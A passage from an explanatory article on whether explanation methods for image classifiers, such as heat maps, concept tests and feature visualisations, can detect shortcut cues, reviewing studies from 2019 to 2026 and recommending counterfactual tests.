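The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out which ones the network used. Its answer changed for 41.7% of images when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour and 3.9% when they changed the block shape. Changing the background altered the answer for 2.6% of images, but in no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

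They then asked 240 people which attributes mattered to the network, and kept 192 valid responses. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw pictures with regions highlighted for concepts a program had found, and a third saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. The table shows the share of correct answers, which would be 50% by guessing.

| What people saw | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background |
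|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted pictures only | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Highlighted concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

One participant noticed that the highlighting covered the animal but not the background, and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Counterfactual images helped more people find the colour cue, but the images' overall advantage over the plain grid was not statistically significant. The images also misled some people about the background, which changed slightly in them although the network did not consistently rely on it.

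### The tag on the horse photographs

Heat maps are more useful when a cue occupies its own region of the image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on a well-known collection of photographs. One was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. They were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the CNN and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier, where 100 means that every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one.

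The CNN's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. On some photographs, the older model's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when setting up the benchmark.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older model no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model labelled it a horse. These edits confirmed the difference that the heat maps had shown between two models with nearly equal scores on the class.

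Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts a model's heat maps into groups, so that people don't have to look through thousands of them. It found four groups in the older model's heat maps for horse pictures: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. It also exposed a shortcut in the CNN. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, which added plain blue strips to many aeroplane pictures, and the CNN used these strips to recognise aeroplanes. The team had missed this when inspecting the heat maps by hand. But the program groups maps by where the highlights fall, so it would probably not separate horses that a model recognises by colour from those it recognises by shape.

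### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they linked one class to a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

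They first checked that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to images that a network had not assigned to the linked class and counting how often the answer switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the cue if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if its answer switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three cues.

If a network relies on the tag, the ideal heat map for a tagged image would highlight only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual maps were to this ideal, where 1 means identical. It also includes guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

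| Heat map | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, clean | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. For the dog photographs, the clean network's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal "tag only" map than those of the network that used the tag. A person who saw either network's map might well conclude that the network relied on the tag.

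The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for hand X-rays without a tag, as an engineer with no tagged images would have to. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, with a similarity score of 0.75. The other three methods gave maps that differed more, scoring 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. But with no tag in the images, the engineer couldn't tell from the difference what was wrong. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

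TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it didn't falsely flag the clean networks. It detected the blur less reliably. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores didn't reveal that the network relied on a tag.

Two hundred people looked at explanations of dog-breed classifiers and rated whether they would recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible planted cues. The table shows the median ratings. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a classifier's answer.

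| What people saw | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Relies on cue, not told | Relies on cue, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who hadn't been warned somewhat more hesitant about the defective classifier, but only those given both a warning and TCAV tended to reject it. These ratings may understate how many people noticed the cue, since Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

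*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic and argues that some types of explanation may help to detect unknown cues. It compares explanations of networks with and without a planted cue, using a method that works for every type of explanation. But a measurable difference between two sets of explanations helps an engineer only if they have a network without the cue for comparison or can recognise the difference by eye.

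### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In more recent trials, explanation methods often succeed when the cue has a fixed place in the image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes horse and zebra classifiers trained with different proportions of watermarked images. It divides each picture into 12 parts, one of them the watermark, and averages the heat maps over many pictures. When 25% of the training images had watermarks, the watermark already had an average importance rank of about 2.3 out of 12. Adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 points, so an accuracy test alone could easily have missed the classifier's reliance on it.

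*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that receive both an image and a text. Its method makes counterfactual changes to each input and flags cases where the model relies unusually heavily on one of them. It flagged every case with a planted image cue, 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, and none of the unaltered cases. The regions it marked also closely matched the planted image cues. However, the method judges whether reliance is unusual against a reference population, so it might miss a shortcut present in most of that population.

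Results for concept methods are mixed. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each step. The paper's own method tracked reliance on the block well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two collections of photographs. On one collection, another concept method's estimates tended to fall as reliance rose, with a correlation of −0.84, partly because the method gave very large weights to real concepts once the classifier had stopped working on clean images.

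Many planted cues are also easy to find without an explanation method. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained on car images with a small white square in the corner scored 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones, so anyone who tested it on clean images would have noticed the problem.

A cue that covers the whole picture is a harder test for explanation methods. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the shortcut is a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast over the entire image. The benchmark treats the outline of the object as the correct explanation. If a network detected the colour cast from the object's own pixels, its explanation could match that outline perfectly even though it was using the shortcut, just as the two fish rules had the same map.

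Other methods search for cues automatically. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch of an image at a time and records the effect on the model's answer. For some ImageNet classes, several models relied strongly on things other than the object, such as watermarks, in many images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how features inside a vision transformer affect one another, and looks for features that strongly influence a class but seldom occur with it in less biased data. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Researchers had already identified both, which suggests the method can find real cues but doesn't show how many of its other findings are wrong.

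There is less evidence about sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that artificial scenes with known contents are too simple to test large autoencoders properly, and that a more realistic set of altered bird pictures was built for another kind of model. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), this works when the feature responds to something in one place, but may fail otherwise. Because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, the highlighted patch may not contain what activated the feature.

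### Feature visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's feature visualisations can change completely while its answers stay almost the same. They added a small classifier to a CNN to distinguish photographs from the artificial pictures produced during feature visualisation. A unit for feathers worked as usual on photographs but copied another unit's response to artificial pictures, so its visualisation could show a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

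This requires tampering with a network, so the researchers also tested an ordinary one. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, it should produce similar activity to photographs of cats. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity it produced was no more similar to that from cat photographs than the activity from photographs of other classes was. The similarity rose in the later layers.

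The problem would remain even with a perfect visualisation, because it shows only the input that a unit responds to most. Suppose colour and stripes each count as 1 when they point to kind A and 0 when they point to kind B. One unit calculates

0.5 × colour + 0.5 × stripes

and another calculates

0.99 × colour + 0.01 × stripes

Both units respond most to an orange striped fish, with a value of 1, and least to a blue plain fish, with a value of 0, so their visualisations could be identical. On an orange plain fish, however, the first unit gives 0.5 and the second 0.99. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, a unit's response to other inputs can't be reliably predicted from its strongest and weakest inputs. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

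### Different explanations for equally accurate models

When researchers retrain a network, its explanations often change although its accuracy doesn't. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured this on gradient maps. For small pictures of clothing, maps of the same picture from networks with different random seeds had a similarity of only 0.25, compared with 0.50 for maps of two different pictures from the same network. Yet all the networks agreed on the label for about 94% of the pictures. But for microscope images of bowel tissue, maps from different networks were very alike, with a similarity of 0.82.

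Another paper called *Agree to Disagree*, by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), reports a similar effect on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a CNN several times to detect fluid in the lungs, with an average accuracy of about 76%. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If *M* is that classifier's accuracy, they define

consistency = 1 − 2 × |*M* − 0.5|

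averaged over pairs of networks. A value of 1 means that the explanations are indistinguishable, and 0 means that the classifier can always tell them apart. The X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.33 with a widely used method called SHAP, and 0.17 with integrated gradients.

Watson and colleagues favour the view that the explanations correctly show the networks using different cues, rather than being unreliable. As a control, they retrained support vector machines, an older type of model whose training depends much less on chance, and got a consistency of 0.94. So random noise in the explanation method can't account for most of the difference between the networks. They also found only weak correlations between consistency and measures of how faithful the explanations were.

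That doesn't show that the networks used different cues. The consistency measure reflects how easily a classifier can distinguish two sets of maps, not how much they differ. If one network always gave slightly more weight to a single pixel, the two sets might be perfectly distinguishable even though the networks relied on the same part of the lungs. A weak link between consistency and faithfulness also doesn't mean the explanations were faithful.

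A theorem by Black and colleagues also shows that different gradients need not mean different answers. They proved that a second two-class model can give exactly the same labels as a first on every input and yet have almost any other gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. For example, let *g* be the brightness of the top left corner of a fish photograph, from 0 to 1, and define a score as

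*g* + 2 if the fish is orange, and *g* − 2 if it is blue

The model labels a fish as kind A when the score is positive. The score is always positive for orange fish and negative for blue ones, so the label depends only on colour. But a small change to the corner alters the score, while a small change to the fish's pixels doesn't, unless the fish's colour is right on the border between orange and blue. The gradient map therefore highlights only the corner, which correctly shows where small changes affect the score but is misleading about what determines the label.

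*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) provides further evidence for the first reading. It describes experiments with a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels. The network did no better than guessing on new digits, yet many heat-map methods still neatly traced the outline of a zero. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that popular methods often disagree about the same model. Differences between models can't explain this, although the methods may disagree partly because they measure different things.

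Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that how much explanations differ also depends on the models' tuning and the choice of similarity measure. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained small add-ons to frozen image networks to predict how people would rate a picture's authenticity. The explanation maps were usually stable when only the random seed changed, but they varied enough between architectures that the researchers combined several networks. The stability across seeds is less surprising than it would be in the other studies, because the frozen part of each network never changed.

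Both readings are therefore right in some cases. The two horse classifiers had different heat maps because they used different cues, as the edited pictures showed. The clean dog classifier's map highlighted a tag, even though the tag almost never changed the classifier's answer. Looking at the maps more closely would not have distinguished these cases, since both showed a bright patch over a tag.

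### From an explanation to a test

The evidence favours using an explanation to form a hypothesis, then changing the suspected cue and measuring how the model's answers change. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach to confirm that their model relied on the tag. *SpurLens* (2025) automates much of the process for models that handle images and text. It proposes possible cues for each object, then compares how well a model recognises the object with and without them. This works only if the image collection is large and varied enough to contain both kinds of picture.

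The change should affect as little else as possible. After covering a tag, for example, a researcher can cover a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image to check that the model isn't just reacting to the cover.

The number of images matters too. If a change alters none of a model's answers on 30 randomly chosen images, it could still alter up to about 10% of the model's answers on such images, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 images, that limit falls to about 1%. Both limits apply only to the kind of image tested, and the model may still use the cue on other kinds, such as blurred photographs in which the stripes are invisible.

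The identical heat maps for the museum's two fish rules at least show that the cue is somewhere on the fish. Two edits are then enough to tell the rules apart. Recolouring an orange striped fish blue at the same brightness changes only the colour rule's output, and replacing its stripes with the opposite pattern, dark where they were light, changes only the stripe rule's output.
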